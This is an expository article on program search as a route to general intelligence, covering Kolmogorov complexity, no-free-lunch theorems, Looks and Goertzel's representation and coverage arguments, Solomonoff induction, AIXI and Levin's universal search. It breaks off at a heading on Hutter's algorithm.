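# Program search for general intelligence and the distribution of problems it must solve

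## Searching for programs and measuring how hard the search is

In program search, a person or a machine looks through many possible programs for one that performs a given task, instead of writing the program directly. Artificial intelligence researchers also call this program synthesis or program induction. It appeals to people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle nearly any kind of problem, because so many problems require finding a procedure that does some job. But there are far too many possible programs to try them all. Researchers disagree about whether this defeats the approach altogether or only on problems that no agent will ever meet.

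A number sequence makes a small example. Take 1, 1, 2, 6, 24. The natural next term is 120, because each term is the one before it multiplied by a counter that goes up by one: 1 × 1, 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 6 × 4, and so 24 × 5. Anyone who knows this has a procedure for producing the sequence, and a procedure precise enough for a machine is a program. Gauthier and Urban (2022), in *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch*, built a system that looks for such programs. Its targets come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of some 350,000 entries. Its language has the constants 0, 1 and 2, two variables, five arithmetic operations, a conditional and three kinds of loop. In that language the sequence above has the program

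loop(x × y, x, 1)

which means: start from 1, and for x rounds multiply the running value by the number of the round. Four rounds give 24 and five give 120. Gauthier and Urban measure the size of a program by counting its symbols and ignoring brackets and commas, so this one has size six.

### Counting the candidates

The language has fourteen symbols, but factorials do not need the more elaborate loop called loop2, which leaves thirteen. There are $13^n$ strings of length n, so each symbol added to the string multiplies the number of candidates by thirteen. A computer that tests a million strings a second can test all 4,826,809 strings of length six in about five seconds. The programs that Gauthier and Urban's system found had an average size of 17.4. At the same speed, testing all the strings of length seventeen would take roughly 270,000 years.

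*Alien Coding* (Gauthier, Olšák and Urban, 2023) points out that not every sequence of symbols in this language is a program. Most of these strings are not, and only 37,500 of the 4.8 million six-symbol strings obey the grammar. Excluding the rest makes the search smaller, but for long programs the number of grammatical strings still grows about twelvefold with each added symbol.

This is exponential growth, in which each increase of one in n multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. Polynomial growth stays below some fixed power of n, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. At n = 50, $n^2$ is 2,500 while $2^n$ is about $10^{15}$. Faster hardware helps little with exponential growth, since a computer thirteen times as fast can search programs only one symbol longer in the same time. For this reason, computer scientists usually call a problem tractable when the time and memory it takes grow at most polynomially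 with its size. The convention is rough (a running time of $n^{100}$ is polynomial but useless in practice), but the arguments about program search mostly rely on it.

### Program space, behaviour and representation

A program space is the set of all programs that a given language allows, usually sorted by length. A program's behaviour is its outputs on the inputs of interest and, where they matter, its running time and memory use. Running time mattered for Gauthier and Urban's system, which found a formula that separates primes from other numbers, a variant of Wilson's theorem. The language can turn that formula into a program that lists the primes. The program is correct, but it failed the system's test because it ran too slowly.

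The representation is the language together with its normal forms, which are standard ways of writing expressions that mean the same thing. It determines how long each program is. For the sequence $x^4 + 324$, Gauthier and Urban's system at first built 324 by repeatedly adding 1, and later found the much shorter $3^4 × 4$. A language with its own symbol for 324 could write the number with one symbol.

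The representation also determines which programs are close to each other. If the multiplication sign in the factorial program becomes a plus sign, the sequence becomes 1, 2, 4, 7, 11. The two programs differ by one symbol, but for x = 10 the first gives 3,628,800 and the second gives 56. *Program Representation for General Intelligence* (Looks and Goertzel, 2009) calls this difficulty "chaotic execution". It hurts any method that improves a program by small edits, because a program that looks almost right may behave nothing like the right one. Looks and Goertzel also describe "over-representation", in which many different program texts behave the same way, as x + x and 2 × x do, so a naive search keeps retesting the same behaviour. They note that, because of such difficulties, clever search methods sometimes do no better than random sampling.

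### The shortest program

In a given programming language, every string of symbols has a shortest program that prints it. The length of that program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A million digits from coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because without a pattern to exploit, the program has to contain the digits themselves.

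No program can compute this quantity for every string. Suppose a routine could. A second program could then go through all strings in order, call the routine on each, and print the first string whose complexity is above one million. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of a million symbols or fewer. But the second program consists of only the routine and a few extra lines. If it is 20,000 symbols long, then the string it prints has a complexity of at most 20,000, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out longer routines, because the threshold can always be set higher than the length of the second program.

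Trying to find a string's complexity by running every shorter program and checking its output fails because some programs never stop, and no general method can tell which. However, the length of any program that prints the string is an upper bound on the string's complexity.

Looks and Goertzel thought such impossibility results mattered less in practice than running time. When search time is limited, a program that never stops is just an extreme case of one that is too slow. They gave the example of checking whether two logical formulae with 500 true-or-false variables are equivalent. A computer could do this by comparing the formulae on all $2^{500}$ settings of the variables. They quoted the complexity theorist Leonid Levin's remark that "only math nerds" would call that number finite. The comparison would eventually end, but it would take far too long to be practical.

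### Hard problems and hard inputs

Satisfiability is the standard example of a finite problem that can take a great deal of computation to solve. The input is a logical formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes the formula true. Checking one setting is quick, but n variables have $2^n$ settings. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard, and so are thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and design. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is unproven. Claims that an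 NP-hard problem is intractable depend on it or on a similar conjecture.

NP-hardness concerns worst-case complexity, the resources an algorithm needs on the hardest input of each size. Average-case complexity is the resources it needs on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, that is, from a list of how likely each input is. The two can be very far apart. Take a satisfiability solver that needs $n^2$ steps on every input of length n except one, on which it needs $2^n$. (The pattern comes from Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of the field.) For n = 50 the worst case is about $10^{15}$ steps. If all inputs of that length are equally likely, the bad one has a probability of $2^{-50}$ and adds a single step to the average, which comes to about 2,501. If the bad input instead turns up half the time, the average is more than 500 trillion. The solver and the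 problem are the same in both cases, and only the distribution has changed. (The formal theory of average-case hardness uses a more robust measure than the plain average.)

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm solves an NP-complete problem (one that is both NP-hard and in NP) exactly on all inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe the hope that an algorithm might still be fast on the inputs that occur in practice. A large part of the dispute is about whether the same hope is justified for program search.

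### Existence, search and generalization

Arguments about program search often conflate three questions: whether a short program that solves the problem exists, whether anyone can find it in reasonable time, and whether it will also work on cases the searcher has not seen. For example, a lookup table that lists 1, 1, 2, 6, 24 is a short program that takes no effort to find, but it cannot produce the sixth term.

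Whether a problem has a small enough program that solves it depends on the problem and on how programs are represented. Looks and Goertzel expressed this as the probability that a problem an agent expects to meet has a close enough solution of at most a given size. People who doubt that search can find a program can still accept that one exists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, which implies that some program behaves as people do. They claim that no method can find such a program from examples in a feasible amount of time. Another paper, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), disputes their proof of this claim.

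A short program can exist and still be hard to find by random search. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a tiny programming language that has eighteen instructions and an end marker, and can express any computable process. One of its programs for the sequence 1, 3, 9, 27 is only six instructions long, but a random draw produces that exact program, end marker included, about once in 900 million tries. Of 164 million randomly drawn programs, some printed sequences that rise by equal steps, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none printed a geometric sequence like 1, 3, 9, 27, the Fibonacci numbers, or a quadratic or cubic sequence.

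They also trained a neural network to write programs in the same language, rewarding it for outputs that helped a second network learn. It had produced a geometric sequence by round 256 of training and the other three kinds by round 512. The researchers estimate that random drawing would have needed more than 53,000 rounds. They had not set these sequences as targets, so the result concerns how often a searcher comes across structured programs, not how well the network would find a program for a given target.

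A program that matches a sequence's known terms may still get later terms wrong, because infinitely many programs agree on any finite list of terms but differ afterward. Gauthier and Urban's system kept the smallest program it found for each sequence. They tested the programs for 12,639 of the solved sequences for which the encyclopedia had a hundred further terms, and more than 92% got all of those terms right. Gauthier and Urban limit their conclusion to the kind of sequence that mathematicians had thought worth recording. In their later work with Olšák, the smallest programs generalized better than the fastest ones.

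Some programs the system found give correct answers at first and then fail. For the sequence 1, 3, 7, 61, which comes from the very fast-growing Ackermann function, it found a program that works by repeated addition. Four terms were too few to determine the rule, so the program matches all of them but gives 13,114,940,639,623 as the fifth. The true fifth term is a tower of powers too large for the encyclopedia to print. An earlier run had rediscovered a test for primes that goes back to Fermat. The test is right for a long stretch but then accepts 341, which is 11 × 31.

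Checking more terms would have caught both mistakes, but only a proof can cover every input. *Sequencelib* (2026) describes a first step toward such proofs. Its software translates programs from the 2022 project into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, compares their output with the known terms, and then tries to prove theorems about their values.

### The disputed question

Can an agent with realistic time and memory find programs that solve the problems it meets, when those problems may be of almost any kind?

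- Looks and Goertzel answer that it can if its representation suits the problems it will actually face, because the search has to be tractable only relative to those.
- Supporters of a universal prior answer that a single weighting of all programs, the universal distribution, which favours short ones, serves for every computable problem, so that the choice of language and of expected problems stops mattering once there is enough computation.
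- Van Rooij and colleagues answer that learning a program with even roughly human-like behaviour from examples is intractable, however good the data and whatever the learning method.

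## The case for tractability on expected problems only

Looks (then at Google) and Goertzel (then at the AI company Novamente) published their argument in the proceedings of a 2009 conference on AGI. They began with the computer scientist Eric Baum's view that a person understands a problem when they have mental programs that solve it and many of its naturally occurring variations. Someone who understands subtraction, for example, can count out change in a currency they have never used. If Baum is right, an AGI has to represent programs, learn them and reason about them. Looks and Goertzel asked what form those programs should take.

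They accepted that the representation of programs would not matter to an agent with unlimited computing power, such as the idealized AIXI, which in effect runs every program that agrees with its observations. But they thought it mattered a great deal to an agent with limited time and memory. Such an agent needs a representation in which useful programs are short and easy to reach by small changes. Which programs are useful depends on the problems the agent will meet.

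### Four difficulties of program spaces

Looks and Goertzel listed four properties that make programs hard to search through: open-endedness, over-representation, chaotic execution and high resource variance.

Open-endedness means that programs have no fixed size or shape. Many learning methods need every candidate to have the same list of parameters, just as a model of house prices might use the floor area and age of every house. Programs have no such shared list, since the third symbol of one program may start a loop while the third symbol of another is a constant.

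Over-representation, in which many program texts behave the same way, gets worse quickly as programs grow. For example, a Boolean formula, the kind of logical formula used in satisfiability, can state that ten variables are all true in 17,643,225,600 ways if "and" joins two things at a time, because the variables can come in any order and the brackets can group them in many ways. Looks (2007) found that drawing a larger sample of random programs is often an inefficient way to get more varied behaviour. He proposed using the meaning of the formulae to choose a more varied sample before testing any of them on the problem. This method improved the results of genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining and randomly changing the best ones so far. The improvements were statistically significant on two standard kinds of test, parity (deciding whether an odd or even number of inputs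 are true) and the multiplexer (using some inputs as an address to pick out another input).

Because execution is chaotic, a small edit can change a program's behaviour completely, as it did with the factorial program. Working software may be less sensitive to edits. *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, a dissertation, reports that small random changes to real software often produce variants that still work. But a searcher usually starts with programs that do not work, and an edit that leaves such a program useless brings the searcher no closer to a solution.

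High resource variance means that programs in the same space need very different amounts of time and memory. A short program can compute the fiftieth Fibonacci number by starting with the first two and adding upward, which takes about fifty additions. Another short program computes each number recursively from the two before it without storing any results, which takes about 40 billion function calls.

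Looks and Goertzel did not expect switching from one general-purpose programming language to another to solve these difficulties. They wanted the searcher to use knowledge of what the symbols mean. The rules for running a program stay the same across problems, so the searcher can use them on each one.

### Coverage

Looks and Goertzel used the following notation to describe what makes a representation good. B is a space of behaviours, with a coordinate for each output of interest and others for running time and memory. A distance on B measures how far apart two behaviours are, giving more weight to differences that matter more to the user. P is a probability distribution over B that gives the probability that the agent needs each behaviour. R(n) is the set of all programs of size n or less.

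Now draw a behaviour b at random from P. R(n) "d-covers (B, P) to extent p" if p is the probability that some program in R(n) behaves within distance d of b:

$$p = \Pr_{b \sim P}\left[\text{some } r \in R(n) \text{ has } \mathrm{dist}(r, b) \leq d\right]$$

In other words, p is the share of expected problems that have a close enough solution of limited size. Looks and Goertzel wanted a representation to have four properties:

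- For a fixed error d, coverage should rise quickly towards 1 as the size limit n goes up.
- For a fixed coverage p, the error should fall quickly towards 0 as n goes up. Suppose the target is the sine curve between 0 and 1, and the language has only addition and multiplication. The program x is off by up to 0.16. Adding a term to get $x - x^3/6$ cuts the worst error to 0.008, and another term, $x^5/120$, cuts it to 0.0002.
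- The size needed for a given coverage and error should be as small as possible. A language that made every program start with 200 symbols of boilerplate could have coverage that shot up just after n = 200, but its programs would still be needlessly long.
- Other things being equal, programs with similar texts should behave similarly. More exactly, the distance between two programs' texts (for example, the number of edits that turn one into the other) should correlate strongly with the distance between their behaviours.

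These properties correspond to the difficulties. Less over-representation means, roughly, that the average program can be shorter. Because B includes time and memory, a strong correlation between text and behaviour also means that a small edit rarely turns a fast program into a slow one.

### An example with ten inputs

Boolean functions with ten true-or-false inputs show how much depends on P. Ten inputs have $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible settings. A function assigns true or false to each setting, so there are $2^{1024}$ functions, or about $10^{308}$. Suppose the language has thirteen symbols (the ten variables, "and", "or" and "not"), with "and" and "or" each joining two parts. Let the distance between two behaviours be the number of settings on which they differ, and require an exact match, so d = 0.

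First let P be uniform, so that every function is equally likely. Covering half of the functions takes at least $2^{1023}$ different formulae. Each symbol is one of thirteen and so carries about 3.7 bits, which means the size limit must be at least 1,023 / 3.7, or about 277 symbols. The true minimum is higher, because many strings of symbols are not formulae and many formulae compute the same function.

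A better language would not help much. With a thousand symbols instead of thirteen, the minimum length would still be about 103 symbols, each chosen from a thousand options. Accepting approximate answers helps more, but not enough. If a formula may be wrong on up to a tenth of the settings, it covers about $2^{475}$ functions, and the minimum length in the thirteen-symbol language falls from 277 symbols to about 148.

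Now suppose the agent will meet only conjunctions of up to three literals. A literal is a variable or its negation, so a typical problem of this kind is "x1 is true, x4 is false and x7 is true". There are 1,161 such functions, counting the empty conjunction, which is always true. If they are all equally likely, coverage grows like this:

| Size limit n | Functions covered | Coverage p |
|---|---|---|
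| 2 | 20 | 2% |
| 3 | 65 | 6% |
| 4 | 201 | 17% |
| 5 | 321 | 28% |
| 6 | 1,161 | 100% |

Six symbols are enough for every problem, and a computer can go through all strings of that length in seconds. Only P has changed, not the language.

The example also shows that a small set of programs can cover most problems only if P puts most of its weight on a small number of behaviours, or on small clusters of similar ones. The representation must then have short programs for those behaviours. Ordinary logical formulae are short for conjunctions but long for the parity of ten inputs. By a theorem of Valeriy Khrapchenko, any formula for this parity made from "and", "or" and "not" must contain at least 100 occurrences of variables, and therefore at least 199 symbols in this language. Adding one symbol for "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two parts is true) reduces this to 19 symbols.

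The distance can also make coverage misleading. A conjunction of three literals is true on only one setting in eight, so a formula that is always false agrees with it on 896 of the 1,024 settings. If d is 128, the four-symbol formula "x1 and not x1" covers all 960 conjunctions of exactly three literals, although it is useless for all of them. Looks and Goertzel assumed that the distance matches the user's preferences, so whoever sets up the measure has to make sure that it does.

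### Normal forms and reductions

Looks and Goertzel proposed normal forms for several types of data. In their Boolean normal form, "and" and "or" can join any number of parts, layers of "and" alternate with layers of "or", and "not" applies only to single variables. This eliminates the different groupings of the ten-variable conjunction but leaves about 3.6 million orderings, which a rule that sorts the variables would remove.

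Reducing duplicates can make some programs longer, however. The formula not(or(x1, x2, x3)) has five symbols, ignoring brackets and commas. In the normal form it becomes and(not(x1), not(x2), not(x3)), which has seven.

Numbers, lists, functions and actions each have their own normal forms. Actions need special versions of "and" and "or" that run their parts in order, because swapping two actions can change the result, whereas swapping the two sides of an ordinary "and" or "or" does not. For example, a door has to be opened before anyone can walk through it.

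The searcher then simplifies programs with reductions, which are rewriting rules that preserve behaviour and never make a program larger. One such rule turns and(x, x, y) into and(x, y). Another kind, called compressive abstraction, finds a repeated pattern and turns it into a new function. Take a list of three expressions:

(a + p + q) × r, (b + p + q) × r, (c + p + q) × r

In Looks and Goertzel's notation, the list (a + p + q) × r, (b + p + q) × r, (c + p + q) × r has 19 symbols. If f(x) stands for (x + p + q) × r, the list becomes f(a), f(b), f(c), and the whole program, including the definition of f, has 15 symbols. The reduction grows with repetition, and a list of ten such expressions would shrink from 61 symbols to 29. Looks and Goertzel warned that finding such patterns seems to take a lot of computation, though perhaps not a prohibitive amount.

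The searcher needs edits that change what a program does, preferably a little at a time. In the ten-input example, adding x3 to and(x1, x2) changes the answer on 128 of the 1,024 settings. Changing "and" to "or" in and(x1, x2, x3) changes it on 768. Both edits make small changes to the program's text, but only the first makes a small change to its behaviour. Looks and Goertzel wanted a set of edits that could reach any program through a series of small changes in behaviour.

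### MOSES and the early experiments

Many of these ideas came from Looks's doctoral thesis, *Competent Program Evolution* (2006). Looks started with optimization methods that test some candidates, build a statistical model of what the good ones have in common, and use the model to choose the next candidates. These methods work well when a problem breaks down into a list of parameters chosen in advance. Programs rarely break down this way, so a person usually had to design a suitable list for each problem by hand, a step Looks wanted to automate.

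Looks called his system MOSES, short for meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search. It takes a promising program, works out which edits could usefully apply to it, and treats each edit as a parameter, rather than modelling the whole space of programs. Suppose the program is and(x1, x2) and there are eight other variables. The system might give each of the eight three settings (leave it out, add it, or add its negation), which produces 6,561 nearby formulae with a fixed list of eight parameters. Open-endedness is no longer a problem within such a small region. In *Scalable estimation-of-distribution program evolution* (2007), Looks describes how MOSES maintains several of these regions at once and uses knowledge of the problem domain to decide where to set them up.

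Looks's thesis reports experiments in which MOSES scaled well and worked on real-world problems. The evidence for the normal forms themselves was narrower. Looks had found that a suitable normal form strengthens the correlation between the text of Boolean formulae and their behaviour. *A Representation of Programs for Learning and Reasoning* (Looks and Goertzel, 2008), an earlier draft of the 2009 paper, also mentions successful tests on toy problems, such as guiding a simulated ant along a trail of food. The published paper states that the improved correlation had been shown only in the Boolean case. Looks and Goertzel proposed the extension to a full programming language but left testing it to future work.

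They also expected trouble with larger programs. Some ways of building the statistical model take time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so ten times as many possible edits can mean a thousand times as much work. They suggested discarding edits that look useless, such as one that makes a formula true in every case, and estimating which pairs of edits would work well together. They acknowledged that discarding edits can go wrong, because an edit that is useless alone may be valuable when combined with another.

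### Help on any problem and help on expected problems

Looks and Goertzel called a representation "generically tractable" if experiments can show that it is tractable without special assumptions about P. By "tractable" they loosely meant having their four properties to a useful degree, not tractable in the polynomial-time sense. Their example was the Boolean normal form. For more complex programs, they thought "some fairly strong assumptions about P will be necessary".

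Looks and Goertzel suspected that the two kinds of help come from different kinds of rewriting. Reductions might help on almost any problem, because removing duplicates is useful whatever the target is. Other rewrites preserve behaviour without shortening the program. For example, a searcher can replace x with "if true then x, otherwise y", and a later edit to the condition can produce a program that chooses between two cases. They thought that complex programs could not be found without such rewrites. But there are far too many to try them all, and which ones are worth trying may depend on P.

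They hypothesized that their normal forms would be fairly tractable whatever P was, and more so for real-world problems. As weak evidence, they noted that many of these forms had been useful on various narrow problems. A footnote added that the claim about any P assumed a weak preference for smaller and faster programs that break down into parts.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Looks and Goertzel did not cite the best-known mathematical support for making assumptions about P. Wolpert and Macready (1995) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible cost function (every way of assigning scores to the candidates). If one algorithm beats another on some cost functions, it must lose on others. According to the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, the result requires that the number of candidates be finite and that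 the algorithm never test the same candidate twice.

Each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Someone who opens the boxes one by one finds their first coin in the first box they open in four arrangements, in the second in two, and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins. The order in which they open the boxes doesn't change these counts, even if they choose each box based on what they have already seen, because opening one box gives no information about the others.

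Learning from examples fails for the same reason. If all Boolean functions of ten inputs are equally likely, someone who has seen 1,023 of the 1,024 answers still has only an even chance of guessing the last. Researchers often test several learning methods on held-out data and choose the one that does best. In the abstract of a later paper, reprinted in Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, Wolpert states that choosing the one that does worst works just as well when averaged uniformly over all problems.

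Wolpert and Macready concluded in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that a searcher must exploit knowledge of the problem to do better than random search. This agrees with Looks and Goertzel's view, but it may seem to rule out any representation that helps on all problems.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out tractability on expected problems, because program search never involves every possible cost function. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) discusses a sharper version of the theorem. When performance is averaged uniformly over a finite set of cost functions, all algorithms perform equally well if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another cost function in the set. For example, if exactly one of three boxes holds a coin, the set of possible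 arrangements is closed, and no order of opening the boxes is better than another. But if coins always fill the boxes from the left, the set is not closed, and starting on the left is better.

In program search, a candidate's score depends on how close its behaviour is to the target. The formulae `and(x, y)` and `and(y, x)` therefore get the same score whatever the target is. Shuffling the scores among candidates could give these two different scores, so the set of cost functions is not closed under permutation. A searcher that skips duplicates never needs more tests than the same searcher without that ability, although recognizing duplicates takes some time. Reductions can therefore help for any P without contradicting the theorems.

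The theorems therefore partly support Looks and Goertzel's position. They show that no searcher does well without some structure in the problems it faces, but not that real problems have the right structure or that anyone can find a representation that exploits it.

### The argument from evolution

Looks and Goertzel accepted assumptions about P because human intelligence also depends on them. Human intelligence evolved under strong pressure from particular kinds of environment, so the two saw nothing philosophically disturbing in an AGI that was tractable only for the problems it would face.

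In Baum's more detailed version of this idea, evolution found a compact genome that could deal with a vast number of problems, and this genome gave people modules and biases that let them learn quickly. People do not have to consider every logically possible explanation of what they see, because their minds mostly produce explanations that make sense in the world they evolved in.

Researchers disagree about how specific those biases are. Evolutionary psychologists often describe the mind as a collection of special-purpose programs for tasks such as recognizing faces, finding food and avoiding predators. The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this picture with one in which the brain is mainly a general learner. Supporters of the general-learning view often cite experiments on newborn ferrets. When Mriganka Sur and colleagues routed signals from the eyes to the part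 of the brain that normally handles hearing, cells there took on features of visual cells.

Looks and Goertzel's argument can hold whether evolution produced a general learner or a set of special-purpose modules. A general learner may still depend on broad regularities, such as the tendency of objects to persist and of nearby things to affect each other. But a designer trying to copy evolution's solution would learn much less about the problem distribution P from such a learner than from a list of modules. And if human thought is a kind of program search, its success shows only that a brain's worth of computing is enough once the right biases are in place, not how hard those biases are to find.

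### Short programs and findable programs

Three of the four properties that Looks and Goertzel wanted concern the size of programs. Size matters for search mainly when programs are so short that a computer can try them all. A computer can do this for the six-symbol conjunctions, but not for programs as long as those for Gauthier and Urban's integer sequences, however good the coverage. Some short programs may also be hard to find by any efficient method.

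The reverse can also happen. Under the uniform P of the ten-input example, no short formula exists for most functions. But suppose the searcher finds out after each test how many of the 1,024 answers are wrong. It can then start with any function, change one answer at a time, and keep each change that lowers the count. After about a thousand tests it has the right function. Written out case by case, the formula would typically be over 12,000 symbols long, but finding it is easy. (The method needs a score that covers all the settings, so it involves no generalization to unseen cases.)

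Only the correlation between text and behaviour helps much in predicting whether a searcher can find a program by improving on earlier attempts. Such a search can fail even when coverage is perfect. Suppose P contains only the parity functions of the different subsets of ten variables, and the language includes "exclusive or". There are 1,024 such functions, and each has a program of at most 19 symbols. Yet any two of them disagree on exactly 512 of the 1,024 settings of the variables. A program with nine of the ten right variables therefore scores no better than one with none of them, so a searcher that relies on gradual improvement cannot tell when it is close. A searcher that knew P could still succeed by trying all 1,024 functions.

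Even when the correlation is high, a search can still get stuck in a region where every small edit makes the program worse, because the correlation is an average over many pairs of programs. Looks and Goertzel gave no bound on search time in terms of the correlation or the other three properties.

Counting symbols can also understate how much work a search takes. A designer can shorten programs by adding symbols for useful functions, but each one gives the searcher more options at every step. Going from thirteen symbols to twenty-six multiplies the number of six-symbol strings by 64. This is worthwhile if the new symbols shorten enough of the expected programs; otherwise it slows the search. Compressive abstraction involves the same trade-off, because each function it creates is another option to try.

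Looks and Goertzel acknowledged that much still depended on guiding the search. They called it a "key hypothesis" of any approach like theirs that an AGI can learn, or its designers can program, the bias needed to pick promising rewrites. Their four properties describe a space in which such guidance would have a good chance of working, but do not provide it.

The largest gap in the argument is the lack of a definite P, the distribution of real-world problems. Looks and Goertzel said that formalizing it was difficult and that they would not attempt it, though Goertzel returned to the subject in later work on measuring intelligence. Without a definite P, nobody can calculate the coverage of a representation for general intelligence or test the claim that it is tractable for the problems an AGI will face. The argument could also become circular if researchers decide which problems are realistic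 based on which ones their system can solve.

Looks and Goertzel also used P in two senses. They defined it as a description of what people know about the problems they expect, but later used it to mean the distribution of problems the AGI would actually need to solve. The two can differ a great deal. A designer who expects conjunctions and limits formulas to six symbols will calculate 100% coverage, but if the agent then has to compute the parity of ten inputs, no formula within the limit will work. Tractability on expected problems helps the agent only to the extent that the expectations are right.

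## The case for a universal prior over all programs

A designer who cannot say which problems an agent will meet could try to prepare it for all of them. Ray Solomonoff published a way to do this in 1964. He gave every program some weight in advance, with shorter programs getting more, and used evidence to eliminate the wrong ones. Leonid Levin later devised a search that tries programs in a similar order. Their methods provide one prior and one search for every problem that a computer can solve, so the designer doesn't have to guess the problem distribution.

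### Solomonoff's prior

Take a programming language in which programs are strings of bits and no program is the beginning of a longer one. Then feed the computer coin flips instead of a program. The flips spell out any particular 10-bit program about once in a thousand tries, and any particular 30-bit program about once in a billion. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the probability that the computer's output starts with x:

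$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here U(p) is the output of program p, and |p| is the number of bits the computer has read by the time it has printed x. The closely related universal distribution m(x) is the probability that the computer prints exactly x and stops. Up to a constant factor, m(x) equals $2^{-K(x)}$, where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x.

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. One program prints 01 forever, and another prints these ten digits and then only ones. Both fit the data, but the second program has to store when to switch. If this makes it 12 bits longer, it has 1/4,096 of the weight of the first, so the predictor assigns a high probability to 0 as the next digit.

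This method of prediction, called Solomonoff induction, makes only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose the true sequence goes on forever and its shortest program has 100 bits. That program gives the sequence a weight of at least $2^{-100}$, and no observation ever eliminates it. The predictor always chooses whichever next digit has more weight, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below $2^{-100}$, so the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes.

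A similar result holds for sequences with some randomness in them. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives Solomonoff's bound for a source whose probabilities μ are computable. If $\xi_t$ is the predictor's probability that digit number t is 0, and $\mu_t$ is the true one, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E\left[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \leq \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + \text{constant}$$

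where E is the average over the sequences that the source can produce. For a source with a 100-bit description, the right-hand side is about 35 plus the constant. Since the sum over infinitely many digits is finite, the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones.

This works because the universal distribution m contains every computable distribution. Li and Vitanyi (1992) explain in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that for every computable distribution P there is a constant c such that c × m(x) is at least P(x) for all x. The constant is about $2^{K(P)}$. If the distribution of an agent's problems has a 500-bit description, then m underestimates the probability of any problem by a factor of at most about $2^{500}$. For a predictor, this factor corresponds to only about 500 mistakes, because each mistake halves the remaining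 weight.

Hutter concluded that sequence prediction has a universal solution if computation is ignored. His AIXI agent extends the method from predicting to acting. At each step, AIXI keeps every program q that could be generating its surroundings, given everything it has done and seen, and weights each by $2^{-|q|}$, where |q| is the program's length. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter described this as a theory that has no adjustable parameters and assumes only that the environment's probabilities are computable. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he argued that AIXI could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent.

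AIXI learns from little data, but it ignores computing time. Hutter's example is RSA, a widely used encryption method. Decrypting RSA messages from the public key requires finding the two prime factors of a large number and then applying a simple formula. Because this rule is short, AIXI would need very little information to learn it, but the known ways of finding the factors are extremely slow. Hutter considered this separation of data from computing time one of the main insights of his theory.

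### Levin's universal search

Solomonoff's prior weights programs but does not find them. Levin's universal search does, for any problem whose answers are quick to check. Factoring is one such problem, since anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

1. In phase i, the search runs every program p shorter than i bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets two.
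2. It checks each output and stops if one is a correct answer.
3. Otherwise it starts the next phase, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

Since the weights $2^{-|p|}$ add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most $2^i$ steps. A program of length |p| that needs t(p) steps, including the check, gets enough time once $2^i$ reaches $2^{|p|} × t(p)$. The whole search therefore takes about

$$2^{|p|} \times t(p)$$

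steps, and starting over in each phase raises this by a factor of at most four. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the best combination of length and speed sets the cost.

Taking the logarithm of this product gives |p| + log t(p), and Levin's complexity measure Kt is the smallest value of that sum for a given output. One more bit of program adds as much to the sum as a doubling of the running time. *Useful Information* (Antunes, 2002) describes Kt as a measure of a string's "age", roughly the logarithm of the time until the string appears when generating all strings from scratch.

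The factor $2^{|p|}$ does not depend on the input. If some program factors numbers quickly, universal search also factors them quickly, apart from a constant factor, even if nobody has ever written that program. The same reasoning applies to satisfiability. If P = NP, then some program finds satisfying settings in polynomial time, and universal search already does so too. (If the formula has no satisfying setting, the search never stops.)

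For a computer that runs a billion steps a second, however, the constant is what matters. The table shows the cost of finding a program that takes 1,000 steps, leaving out the overhead of restarting:

| Length of the program | Time to find it |
|---|---|
| 30 bits | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 36 years |
| 60 bits | 36,500 years |

Sixty bits is about sixteen symbols in Gauthier and Urban's language for integer sequences, and the programs their system found were slightly longer than that on average. Still, Hutter notes that Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues used universal search to solve rather difficult machine-learning problems. Researchers can also shorten the search by giving more weight to instructions used in solutions to earlier problems, although the prior then depends on those problems.

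### Hutter's algorithm and AIXItl

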